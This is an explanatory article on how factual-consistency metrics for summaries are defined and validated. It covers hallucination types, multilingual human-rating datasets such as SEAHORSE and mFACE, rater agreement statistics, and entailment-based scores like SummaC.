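# Factual-consistency metrics for summarisation: what entailment scores and human ratings measure, and how they vary across languages

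## Summaries, hallucination and how a consistency score is tested

A factual-consistency metric is a program that scores how well a source text supports a summary of it, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers use these metrics to compare summarisation systems, filter out bad summaries and estimate how often language models make things up. Human readers remain the standard, but reading a whole article to check each summary is slow and expensive. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, point out that current language models write so fluently that older quality scores no longer separate good summaries from bad, and that even the largest models sometimes insert claims that have no basis in the source.

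Some metrics rely on a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that decides whether one text follows from another. Others are trained on human ratings of summaries. The best-known multilingual collection of these ratings is *SEAHORSE* (2023), which covers 96,645 summaries in six languages. A third approach is to prompt a general language model for a rating. When a metric is used on languages other than English, two questions are easily confused. One is whether it ranks better summaries above worse ones within a single language, and the other is whether a score of 0.8 means the same in Turkish as in German. A metric can rank summaries well within each language even if its scores are not comparable between languages.

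### Three summaries of one article

Take a British news report from 2015. Zac Goldsmith, an MP, has won the vote to become the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. His main rival is likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan, and the current mayor, Boris Johnson, will step down next year. Here are three summaries:

| Summary | Does the article support it? | Was it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election. | Yes | Yes |
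| Former London mayor Sadiq Khan has been chosen as a candidate. | No: Khan appears only as a likely rival | No |
| Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election. | No: the article does not give the year of the election | Yes |

The article and both kinds of error come from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, the origin of the distinction that later work on summaries uses. A hallucination is any stretch of a summary that the source does not support. It is intrinsic if it distorts what the source contains, as with Khan's invented past as mayor, and extrinsic if it adds something the source lacks, as with the year. Paraphrases do not count as hallucinations, and neither does anything a reader can infer from the source. (A reader could get from "next year" to 2016 only by knowing when the article appeared.)

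Distortions and additions are not always easy to tell apart. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an obituary for a woman who died aged 92 and a summary that says she died at 87. The error seems closer to a distortion, because 87 replaces the age given in the obituary, but it also resembles an addition, because the number 87 appears nowhere in the obituary.

A summary is factually consistent, or faithful, if the source supports every statement in it. It is factual if its statements are true of the world. The summary with the year in it is factual but not consistent. A summary that repeats a mistake from its source article is consistent but false, and under the *SEAHORSE* rules, raters should answer "yes" when asked whether the source supports it. The literature uses these terms loosely. Honovich and colleagues treat "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and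 "factual" as synonyms, and "factuality" in the title of Ramprasad and Wallace's paper mostly means support by the source.

Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault for a summary to add a true statement that the source doesn't support. Maynez and colleagues accepted such additions when they improve the summary, as when a sports report draws on the writer's knowledge of the game. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, also allow that they could improve summaries, and note that hardly anyone has tried to evaluate them. Honovich and colleagues count every unsupported statement as an error, true or not. They argue that judgements of truth depend on what the judge knows and believes, whereas whether a given text supports a statement is a better-defined question. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, also count every unsupported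 statement as an error, but because the summarisers of the time were mostly wrong when they added anything.

That practical reason rests on a study by Maynez and colleagues, in which three annotators marked each of 2,500 summaries of BBC articles. All four systems tested produced some hallucinated content in 73% to 79% of their summaries. Most of it was extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic material was wrong. But for the one system pretrained on large amounts of general text, 7.8% of summaries were unsupported yet true, compared with 2.6% to 5.4% for the other three. Models have since absorbed far more general knowledge, so the share of additions that are true has probably risen, and the percentages from 2020 are no guide to current systems. The case for today's consistency metrics therefore has to rest on the argument from definition, which does not depend on how much general knowledge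 a model has absorbed.

### Where the summaries come from

Much of the evidence on these metrics rests on five collections, each of which pairs articles with human-written reference summaries.

- XSum, from Narayan and colleagues (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, consists of about 227,000 BBC articles in English. The summary is the single sentence that introduces the article, usually by the same journalist.
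- CNN/DailyMail has about 312,000 English news articles. The summary is the list of bullet-point highlights from the web page, joined into one text.
- XL-Sum, from Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2021), in *XL-Sum*, does for 44 languages roughly what XSum does for English, with about a million BBC articles and their opening paragraphs in bold.
- MLSum, from Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *MLSUM*, has 1.5 million newspaper articles in French, German, Spanish, Russian and Turkish, with one newspaper for each language.
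- WikiLingua, from Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2020), in *WikiLingua*, takes how-to guides in 18 languages from the website WikiHow. Each step of a guide opens with a one-sentence summary, and these sentences together form the reference.

Reference summaries are themselves often inconsistent with their articles. In the BBC collections, the "summary" is the opening of the article, which the dataset builders removed from the source text. A first name or job title that appears only in the opening then has no support in the remaining text. Hasan and colleagues asked evaluators whether the references contained information that could not be inferred from the article. Evaluators found such information in 72% of XSum references and 25% of those in CNN/DailyMail. In the ten XL-Sum languages they checked, the share ranged from 25% in Arabic to 43% in Spanish. The references almost never contradicted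 the article, and more than three quarters of the XL-Sum additions were small, such as the "Joe" in "President-elect Joe Biden" or a spelled-out acronym. The evaluators worked in languages they knew well, so the gap between Arabic and Spanish may reflect differences between evaluators as much as differences between texts.

This is one reason why ROUGE, the score summarisation papers have reported most often, cannot measure consistency. ROUGE counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary, so a system scores higher for guessing "2016" if the journalist's reference includes it. Overlap is also a poor measure of whether the source supports a summary, because one wrong name barely reduces the overlap and a faithful paraphrase can remove most of it.

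Comparing the summary with the article instead of the reference does not help much. In one *SEAHORSE* example, the article is headed "UN human rights chief backs Apple in FBI encryption row" and the summary only rewords the headline. The human rater accepted the summary, and a metric trained on the ratings gave it 0.98. ROUGE-L, a ROUGE variant based on the longest sequence of words the two texts share in the same order, gave it 15.66 out of 100, in the bottom tenth of its scores. ROUGE-L made the opposite error on a summary of a guide to not crying at funerals, which began "Make your face feel emotional". The rater rejected that summary and the trained metric gave it 0.15, but its ROUGE-L score of 33.59 was around the 80th percentile.

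### Checking a metric against people

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human judgements of the same summaries, a process called meta-evaluation. Many earlier studies averaged the metric's scores and the human ratings for each summarisation system, then correlated the averages. Honovich and colleagues objected that this reveals little about individual summaries, which matter to anyone trying to filter out bad ones. They converted eleven existing datasets to one yes/no consistency label per text, using strict criteria. In SummEval, for example, a summary counts as consistent only if all three expert raters gave it five out of five.

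With labels of this kind the usual statistic is ROC AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen consistent summary scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Suppose a metric gives three consistent summaries 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two inconsistent ones 0.6 and 0.2. That makes six pairs:

| | Inconsistent, 0.6 | Inconsistent, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent, 0.9 | right order | right order |
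| Consistent, 0.7 | right order | right order |
| Consistent, 0.4 | wrong order | right order |

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the ROC AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect metric gives 1.

The name refers to the area under a curve, which plots the share of consistent summaries that pass against the share of inconsistent ones that pass as the threshold falls from above 0.9. In the example, two thirds of the consistent summaries pass before any inconsistent one does. Then the inconsistent one scoring 0.6 passes, followed by the last consistent summary and finally the inconsistent one scoring 0.2. The area under this stepped curve is ½ × ⅔ + ½ × 1, which is 5/6 again.

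ROC AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If all five scores are halved, it is still 0.83, but a threshold of 0.5, which passed two of the three consistent summaries before, now passes none. If the original scores came from one language and the halved ones from another, the metric would have the same ROC AUC in both languages, but no single threshold would work the same way in both.

Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, measured how much this matters in English. He took eleven metrics and nine of the datasets from *TRUE*, fitted a rule for turning scores into yes/no decisions on eight datasets, and tested it on the ninth. Average ROC AUC across the metrics was 73.9 out of 100, but average accuracy was 64.0. Q², which generates questions from a text and checks the answers, ranked third by ROC AUC but first by accuracy.

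Plain accuracy can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of consistent and inconsistent summaries in a dataset. In Opitz's results, BLEU, another word-overlap score, had a ROC AUC of 49.3 on the BBC summaries from Maynez and colleagues, no better than guessing, but an accuracy of 89.8%. On SummEval its accuracy was 18.5%. The fitted rule labelled practically every summary inconsistent, so its accuracy nearly matched the share of inconsistent summaries in each dataset, which was 89.8% for the BBC summaries and 18.4% for SummEval.

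Balanced accuracy removes this effect. Laban and colleagues chose it because the share of consistent summaries in their six datasets ran from 6% to 91%. It is the average of two rates:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

The first fraction is the share of consistent summaries that pass the threshold, and the second is the share of inconsistent ones that fail it. A metric that gives every summary the same label now scores exactly 50%. However, someone has to choose the threshold. With the five scores above, a threshold of 0.5 gives (⅔ + ½)/2, or 0.58, while 0.65 gives (⅔ + 1)/2, or 0.83. Laban and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each dataset on labelled examples from it, so their figures apply to a user who already has some human labels for the texts in question, and in many languages no such labels exist.

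Metrics can also be tested without thresholds, by comparing summaries two at a time. *BUMP* (2022) pairs a faithful summary with one that contains an error, and counts how often a metric gives the one with the error the lower score. Q², which had the highest accuracy in Opitz's table, did worse than ROUGE and BLEU on this test, so a ranking of metrics is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

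Many papers also report Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 to 1 with 0 for no relation. To use it with yes/no ratings, write "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The formula then reduces to

$$r = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average scores of the consistent and inconsistent summaries, $s$ is the standard deviation of all the scores and $p$ is the share of summaries that are consistent. For the same five scores this comes to 0.54, well below the 0.83 of the ROC AUC, so the two kinds of figure should not be read on one scale. Pearson correlation also depends on the mix. If nearly all the summaries in a language are consistent, $r$ will be low even for a metric that separates good from bad as well as it does elsewhere. On the *SEAHORSE* ratings for support by the source, ROUGE-L manages a Pearson correlation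 of 0.13 and a ROC AUC of 0.55.

All of these statistics take the human labels as given, but people disagree too. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. When *SEAHORSE* raters judged whether the source supports all the information in a summary, pairs of them agreed 73% of the time. If about half the answers are "yes", two people answering at random would disagree half the time, so alpha would be roughly 1 − 0.27/0.50, or 0.46, close to the published value of 0.47. Raters agreed 93% of the time on whether a summary is comprehensible, yet alpha was only 0.49, because most summaries are comprehensible and raters would agree nearly as often by chance.

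## What human raters judge when they rate attribution

Attribution is the human judgement that a source supports all the information in a summary. *SEAHORSE* raters used the definition from another Google project, *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023), which calls it Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement is attributable to a source if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to the source, [statement]". Raters of news summaries test this by putting "According to the news article" in front of the summary.

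The formal version also covers sentences that make no sense alone. Suppose a chatbot has just named George Harrison's first solo album, "Wonderwall Music", and the user asks how old he was when it came out. Nobody can check the answer "he was 25 years old" without first working out who "he" is and which moment the sentence is about. The reader has to replace it with a fuller sentence of the same meaning, such as "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Linguists call this fuller sentence an explicature. Let $s$ be the original sentence, $c$ its context (the text before it and the time of reading) and $P$ the source. Then $s$ is attributable to $P$ if

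- $s$ has a clear meaning in $c$,
- its explicature $E(c,s)$ is a statement that readers can understand without any other text, and
- a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to $P$, $E(c,s)$".

The time of reading matters for sentences like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which was false in 2010 and true in 2020.

The third condition makes attribution depend on what readers accept, and the definition does not specify how confident they have to be. Rashkin and colleagues describe the generic hearer as an idealisation. In practice, a pool of raters takes the place of this hearer, and raters differ in what they know and how strictly they apply the test.

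Raters had to check every piece of information in the summary and answer "no" if the article lacked any of it or the summary changed any detail, even slightly. Misleading wording and missing context also counted as failures. As a guide to accuracy, the instructions used a question from the ethics handbook of NPR, the American public radio network: would the source agree with the interpretation?

### Cases that are hard to judge

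A mistake copied from the article still counts as attributable, because Rashkin and colleagues told raters to ignore whether the source is correct. They leave the quality of sources to a separate evaluation.

Raters should answer "no" on attribution if a summary adds a fact that the article lacks, even if the fact is true. In one of the examples for raters, taken from question answering, the source document gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, and the system answered "late 1904". The subway did open in late October of that year, but the document doesn't show that, so the correct rating is "no".

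Inferences are harder to settle by rule. In their instructions, Rashkin and colleagues accept the inference that Albanians are the largest group in a town when a table lists 87,814 Albanians, 624 Serbs and 361 Roma. They also accept Harrison's age, which a reader can calculate from his birth in February 1943 and the album's release in November 1968. They are less sure about the claim that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the sum is right. However, the source doesn't identify these films as the trilogy, and it specifies the theatrical edition only for the first. Raters who know the films will probably accept the claim without noticing the gap, but those who have never heard of them may not.

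Even the people who write the instructions can lack the necessary background. One of their examples is a summary of a rugby match that Saracens lost to Clermont. The explanation for raters lists the stadium's name and the use of "the sarries" for the opposing team as unsupported. But "Sarries" is Saracens' own nickname, and the article confirms what the summary reports about their forwards. The correct rating is still "no" because of the stadium, but a rugby fan would find only that one error.

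In other cases the article makes the rating difficult. *SEAHORSE* includes a story headlined "Wyoming diplodocus skeleton bought for Denmark museum", with the summary "A diplodocus skeleton has been bought by the Natural History Museum of Denmark." The headline suggests that someone else bought the skeleton. The article later reports that the museum itself bought it for £400,000 after a donation from a foundation, but then the foundation's chairman describes the dinosaur as a present to the museum, which fits the headline better. The rater answered "yes", which is correct for the article as a whole, but a rater who stopped at the headline would have answered "no".

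Rashkin and colleagues compared their raters with two experts from the project on 50 news summaries and 50 answers to questions. The experts were stricter. Most disagreements about whether a document supported an answer were over names. One question was about a charity that John Mayer works for, and the document's sentence about the charity's creation gives the founder's name only as "mayer". The raters assumed this was the same man and accepted the answer, but the experts rejected it.

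### Six questions about each summary

*SEAHORSE* has 22,339 summaries in English and about 15,000 each in German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They summarise roughly 32,000 articles from XSum, XL-Sum, MLSum and WikiLingua, and the mix varies by language. German has newspaper articles and how-to guides but no BBC articles, because XL-Sum does not include German, whereas Turkish has BBC articles and how-to guides.

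For every summary, raters answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to six questions:

1. Can the rater read and understand the summary?
2. Is it free of unnecessary repetition?
3. Is it grammatically correct?
4. Is all the information in it fully attributable to the article?
5. Does it capture the main ideas of the article?
6. Does it represent the article concisely?

Raters see only the summary for the first three questions and get the article at the fourth (Q4). A "no" to the first question ends the task, since a summary without a clear meaning can't be checked against the article. Rashkin and colleagues also hid the source at first and found this crucial for getting strict answers about clarity, because people tend to forgive a vague summary when they can use the article to make sense of it.

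Raters never compare a summary with the reference summary, so a summary that differs completely from the journalist's version can still get six "yes" answers. The questions overlap. Under the instructions, a summary with unsupported information cannot be a concise representation of the article. Raters followed this closely, answering "no" to question 6 in over 99% of cases where they answered "no" to question 4 or 5.

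The raters were paid full-time annotators, and those working in languages other than English were bilingual. They received the same instructions in English, with examples in the language they were rating. For training, the developers prepared 109 summaries with "gold" ratings, which they considered correct. Each new rater judged 20 to 30 of these. Those who did well moved on to the real task, and the others received feedback and judged another 10 to 20, as many times as necessary. The developers later removed a few approved raters and discarded their ratings. This training should make raters judge more alike, but it also builds the developers' view of borderline cases into the labels.

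### Why reference summaries do badly

The summaries come from nine sources. One is the human-written reference, and the other eight are versions of three Google models: the English-only T5, its multilingual counterpart mT5, and the much larger language model PaLM. The developers included weak systems to collect many kinds of error, including two they stopped training after only 250 steps. The table gives the share of "yes" answers to three of the questions.

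| Source of the summaries | Comprehensible | Attributable (Q4) | Main ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| PaLM, given one example | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| PaLM, fine-tuned | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| mT5, 13 billion parameters | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| mT5, 300 million parameters | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| The same, under-trained | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters (English only) | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
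| T5, 220 million parameters (English only) | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| The same, under-trained (English only) | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Within each family, larger and better-trained models mostly do better, which suggests that the raters were picking up real differences. The exception is PaLM, which scored slightly higher on attribution when given a single example than after fine-tuning on thousands of summaries, and did so in four of the six languages. This is probably because it copied from the articles: in 14% of its summaries, the first fifth of the summary was identical to the beginning of the article. Copied sentences are nearly always attributable, but they often miss the article's point, and this version of PaLM captured the main ideas much less often than the fine-tuned one. Summaries can therefore be poor even when their Q4 rate is high. All of these models are several generations old,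 so the rates are useful for showing how raters treat different kinds of output, but they don't indicate how often current models hallucinate.

Raters understood 97% of the reference summaries but found only 54% attributable, a smaller share than for either version of PaLM. One cause is that some names and titles appear only in the BBC openings. More generally, the people who wrote the references were mostly not trying to replace the article.

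Rashkin and colleagues found almost the same rate, 54.1%, in a sample of the bullet-point references from CNN/DailyMail. A system that only copies whole sentences from the article scored 99.4% on this test, and one that writes its own sentences scored 87.2%. Some of the bullet points refer to a headline or picture that readers could see on the web page, and others rely on what readers already know. For example, one article reports that the football club Blackpool is in talks to sign Thomas Piermayr, and its reference adds that Blackpool are bottom of the Championship, England's second division. The article does not give the club's position, but it mentions that Blackpool expect to play in League One next season, from which a football fan could infer that the club is going down, but not that it is last.

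So a metric that gives low scores to nearly half of the references may be right. A model trained on such references can still do better on attribution than the references themselves, as fine-tuned PaLM did.

### How far raters agree

Most *SEAHORSE* summaries have a single rating, but a subset has three, which gave the developers 8,920 repeated annotations for measuring agreement. On Q4, where pairs of raters agreed 73% of the time on average, the figures by language are:

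| German | Spanish | Turkish | Russian | English | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

If a share $p$ of the answers is "yes", two people answering at random in those proportions disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. This probability is 0.50 when $p$ is 0.5 and still 0.48 when $p$ is 0.6, which is why 73% agreement gives an alpha of only 0.47.

The table above is hard to interpret because, by the same formula, alpha also depends on the share of "yes" answers. If half of the answers were "yes", alpha would be 1 − 0.19/0.50, or 0.62, for German and 0.36 for Vietnamese. If instead 80% of the German answers were "yes", chance disagreement in German would fall to 0.32 and alpha to 0.41, not far above Vietnamese. German raters may be more consistent, or German summaries may be easier to judge because more of them are fine. Reading instructions in a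 second language cannot be the main cause of disagreement, because the English result is the second lowest.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much noise there is in a single rating. Suppose that every summary has a correct answer and that each rater misses it with the same probability $e$, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.73$$

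which gives $e \approx 0.16$. About one label in six would then be wrong, and even a perfect metric would match only 84% of them. A majority vote of three raters would be wrong $3e^2(1-e) + e^3$ of the time, or about 7%. The real gain from voting is probably smaller, because raters make mistakes on the same difficult summaries, and some summaries, like the claim about the "Lord of the Rings" films, may have no correct answer.

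Raters agreed more than this in the study by Rashkin and colleagues, where five people from a team of nine judged each news summary. Pairs of raters agreed on attribution 89% of the time, with an alpha of 0.69, and raters agreed with the experts 86% of the time. But the nine worked together in Hyderabad, in one language, under one project manager, and two of the three systems they judged copied most or all of their text from the article, which made those summaries easy to rate. *SEAHORSE* has more languages, more raters and many more summaries that are partly wrong.

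Length also seems to affect how well raters agree. At the end of the project, raters still needed an average of 264 seconds for a news summary, compared with 73 seconds for an answer to a question. News summaries had the lowest alpha for attribution of all the tasks in the study. When Rashkin and colleagues later asked annotators what took the longest, many mentioned reading the source.

### Two other multilingual collections

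The mFACE dataset covers many more languages, with fewer summaries in each. Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, took 100 BBC articles for each of 45 languages in XL-Sum, counting Chinese and Serbian twice because each has two scripts. For every article they collected ratings of the reference summary and six model summaries, about 31,500 summaries in all, with three raters per summary.

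The 388 raters were native speakers who also knew English, and all of them received the same English instructions. To take part, they had to score at least 85% on a 25-question test, and they then completed two pilot rounds with feedback. Raters first judged how comprehensible the summary was on a three-point scale, without seeing the article. Then they saw the article and answered two yes/no questions: whether the summary was attributable to the article, using the "according to" test, and whether the summary was good overall.

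In mFACE, only 31% of the references passed the attribution question, compared with 44% to 52% of each model's summaries. Yet the references had the highest average score for comprehensibility. The gap between 31% in mFACE and 54% in *SEAHORSE* probably has to do with the sources. All the mFACE references are openings of BBC articles, while *SEAHORSE* also has newspaper summaries and how-to guides.

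Changing the question and the raters can affect attribution ratings even more than changing the sources. When Hasan and colleagues built XL-Sum, their evaluators found information that the article doesn't support in 25% of the Arabic references. The mFACE raters rejected 86% of the Arabic references they saw. The articles differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Hasan and colleagues asked whether a summary contained information that a reader could not infer, which leaves room for generous inference, whereas the mFACE raters had to confirm that everything in it was fully attributable. A reported share of unsupported summaries is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which question the raters answered.

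*METAL* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) is smaller again and uses a more capable model. The researchers had GPT-4 summarise 100 XL-Sum articles in each of ten languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Japanese, Russian, Swahili and Turkish. To vary the quality, they asked for one good and one deliberately bad summary of each article and kept one at random. Three native speakers rated each of the 1,000 summaries on five criteria, including a yes/no label for hallucination decided by majority vote.

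Raters found hallucination only slightly more often in the summaries GPT-4 made deliberately bad (158 of 520, or 30%) than in the "good" ones (128 of 480, or 27%). The gap was larger for coverage of key information, where 202 of the bad summaries (39%) got the lowest score, against 124 of the good ones (26%). GPT-4 apparently made its summaries worse mainly by leaving things out.

Hada and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which also corrects for chance. For hallucination it was above 0.6 in every language except English, where it was 0.54. These values are higher than the alpha of 0.47 in *SEAHORSE*, but reviewers checked samples of the METAL annotations and sent ambiguous cases back for a second round, which improves agreement partly by removing disagreements over borderline summaries. The hallucination label is also looser, since it is meant to catch "unwarranted" departures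 from the passage and a rater could decide that a harmless addition is acceptable.

The table sets the collections side by side, with the news summaries from Rashkin and colleagues in the first row.

| Collection | Languages | Summaries | Ratings per summary | References judged attributable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues | 1 | 200 from each of four sources | 5 | 54% |
| *SEAHORSE* | 6 | 96,645 | mostly 1 | 54% |
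| mFACE (Aharoni and colleagues) | 45 | about 31,500 | 3 | 31% |
| METAL (Hada and colleagues) | 10 | 1,000 | 3 | no references rated |

For a fixed budget, collecting one rating per summary gives a metric more varied examples to learn from, while collecting three ratings per summary gives a more reliable test on fewer summaries. The size of *SEAHORSE* therefore makes it more useful for training metrics than for judging whether any one summary is consistent.

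### What one yes or no leaves out

All four collections give each summary a single label. The rugby summary fails because it names a stadium that the article does not mention. A summary that reported the wrong winner would get the same "no", as would an entirely invented one, though someone filtering summaries for a news site would want to treat these differently. The label also does not show which words are wrong, so it gives a metric no direct training signal for locating errors.

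Counting errors is a problem too, because longer summaries have more chances to fail. Suppose that a system gets each separate claim right 95% of the time and that its errors are independent. A summary with three claims passes with probability $0.95^3$, or 86%, and one with ten claims with probability $0.95^{10}$, or 60%. The system is equally reliable in both cases. In *SEAHORSE* the median reference is 227 characters long and the median summary from the largest T5 model 115, so some of the difference in their Q4 rates may come from length alone. (It can't be the whole story, since the PaLM summaries that scored highest were longer still.)

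*SEAHORSE* dropped "Unsure" answers and duplicate ratings before training its metrics. "Unsure" would be the natural answer for a borderline summary, but it is of little use for training a yes/no classifier.

There are still good reasons to give a whole summary a single label. Two sentences can each be supported by the article but give a false impression together, for instance when the summary puts events in the wrong order or a pronoun refers to the wrong person. Raters who judge one sentence at a time can miss this. Rashkin and colleagues therefore chose to rate whole summaries, and they tested the choice by giving 200 news summaries to new groups of untrained annotators under different rules.

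Rating each sentence separately took 258 seconds per summary, against 204, and annotators found it harder. Another group, who used a five-point scale from "not at all" to "fully" attributable, found the task easiest but took longer on partly supported summaries. All versions of the task produced the same ranking of summarisation systems, so a yes/no label seems to be enough for comparing how faithful systems are.

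The results for individual summaries were less reassuring. The annotators' majority verdict under the original yes/no rules matched the experts on 27 of the 50 summaries that both groups had rated. With the five-point scale, it matched on 31 if only a five counted as "yes", and on 27 if a four was enough. With so few summaries, these differences could easily be due to chance. The low totals matter more, because they suggest that untrained annotators, even in groups, are a poor substitute for trained ones.

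## Entailment as a measure of consistency

Metrics built on natural language inference (NLI) need no human ratings of summaries. An NLI model reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The argument for using such a model on summaries has two steps:

1. A summary is consistent if and only if its source entails it.
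2. An NLI model gives a high entailment score when the premise entails the hypothesis, and a low one otherwise.

Researchers began scoring summaries with natural language inference (NLI) models because labelled summaries were scarce, while hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs had already been collected for NLI, including 392,702 in the training set of MNLI, an English dataset covering ten genres. The model takes the source as premise and the summary as hypothesis, and its entailment score measures consistency only if two assumptions hold. The first, that a summary is consistent if the source entails it, is nearly a definition, although "entails" can be stricter than what readers mean by "supports". The second, that the score shows whether the source entails the summary, is an empirical claim, and it did not hold for the first models that researchers tried on summaries.

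### From three labels to one score

Take the premise "The council voted on Monday to close the library." It entails "The council held a vote", contradicts "The council voted to keep the library open" and is neutral towards "The vote was unanimous". For each pair of texts, an NLI model computes a raw number for entailment, neutral and contradiction ($s_e$, $s_n$ and $s_c$). The softmax function then turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

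$$p_e = \frac{\exp(s_e)}{\exp(s_e)+\exp(s_n)+\exp(s_c)}$$

If an entailment model's raw scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction are 2, 1 and 0, softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The consistency score is the probability of entailment, 0.67.

A score that uses only $p_e$ treats "neutral" and "contradiction" alike. This makes sense for summaries, because a claim that the vote was unanimous is invented if the article doesn't say so, even if nothing in the article contradicts it. *FALSESUM* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022) merges the two categories in training, using only the labels "entailment" and "non-entailment".

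Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, warn against reading the result as a probability, although it looks like one, especially for texts unlike the training data. A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of summaries with that score are consistent. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *WeCheck*, plotted the scores of three metrics of similar accuracy on BBC summaries. One metric gave many scores near 0 and many near 1, while the other two gave confident scores only at the low end. So even within English, the same score can mean different things on different metrics.

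### Why the first attempts failed

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tested whether entailment scores could help a summariser make fewer mistakes. A summariser can produce several candidate summaries of an article, so they scored each candidate and chose the highest. They compared single sentences, since NLI models learn from single sentences. For a summary with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a source document $D$, the score was

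$$\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{d \in D} p_e(d, s_j)$$

Each summary sentence gets its highest entailment score against any source sentence, because one supporting sentence is enough. The formula then averages these scores across the summary, because every summary sentence needs support.

They first tried this on 107 news articles, each with five candidate summaries, of which at least one was consistent and at least one was not. The summariser's own first choice was inconsistent for 42.1% of the articles. Two of the five NLI models lowered this rate slightly, to 39.3% and 38.3%, and two raised it, to 45.8% and 51.4%. Only BERT, the newest and strongest of the five, lowered it clearly, to 28.0%.

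On 100 new articles, they used one of the weaker models, because BERT was not ready in time, and had it choose from 100 candidate summaries per article. The share of inconsistent summaries rose from 26% to 29%. A difference of three summaries could easily be chance, so this is better evidence that the method didn't help than that it did harm. The larger number of candidates may also have hurt, because the top score out of 100 is more likely to belong to a summary the model overrates.

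In one example, an article reports that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser opened for inspection a day after he died. A candidate sentence wrongly claimed that "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five models gave it an entailment score of at least 96%, and only BERT gave a correct alternative a higher score. On 373 such pairs, the best model scored the wrong sentence higher 32.4% of the time, while people chose the wrong sentence 16.1% of the time.

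Falke and colleagues suspected that the models had seen too little news text and relied on word overlap, a weakness that also affects later metrics. Other researchers soon did better on the same data. *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models* (2020) reports significantly higher accuracy for newer models trained on both MNLI and ANLI, a dataset whose annotators wrote examples to fool existing models. In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020), Goyal and Durrett checked grammatical relations between words instead of whole sentences and came close to human performance on the pairs. In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020), Wang, Cho and Lewis beat the original NLI models by answering the same questions from the source and from the summary, then comparing the answers.

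### SummaC and the unit of comparison

Laban and colleagues attributed NLI's poor record to the length of the texts. NLI models are trained on pairs of sentences, but many researchers had given them a whole article and a whole summary at once. In one example, a model gave a three-sentence summary a score of 0.91, although its last sentence was unsupported. When the same model compared that sentence with each source sentence separately, the highest score was 0.04.

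Their simpler metric, SummaC-ZS (for "zero-shot"), scores every source sentence against every summary sentence, takes the maximum for each summary sentence and averages the maxima. The three summary sentences in the example have maxima of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the summary would score 0.985.

Falke and colleagues had used the same formula. Laban and colleagues' comparisons suggest that it now worked mainly because the NLI models had changed. The table gives the average balanced accuracy of SummaC-ZS on their six datasets.

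| Training data of the NLI model | Whole article against whole summary | Sentence against sentence |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 56.4% | 70.3% |
| MNLI and VitaminC | 72.1% | 72.1% |

VitaminC pairs each claim with two versions of a Wikipedia passage, often only slightly different, one that supports the claim and one that doesn't. Splitting the texts improves the score of a model trained only on MNLI by 14 points, but makes no difference once VitaminC is added to the training data. With the oldest of Falke and colleagues' five models, sentence-by-sentence scoring reaches only 56.9%. Splitting therefore compensates for a weakness that better training data can also remove.

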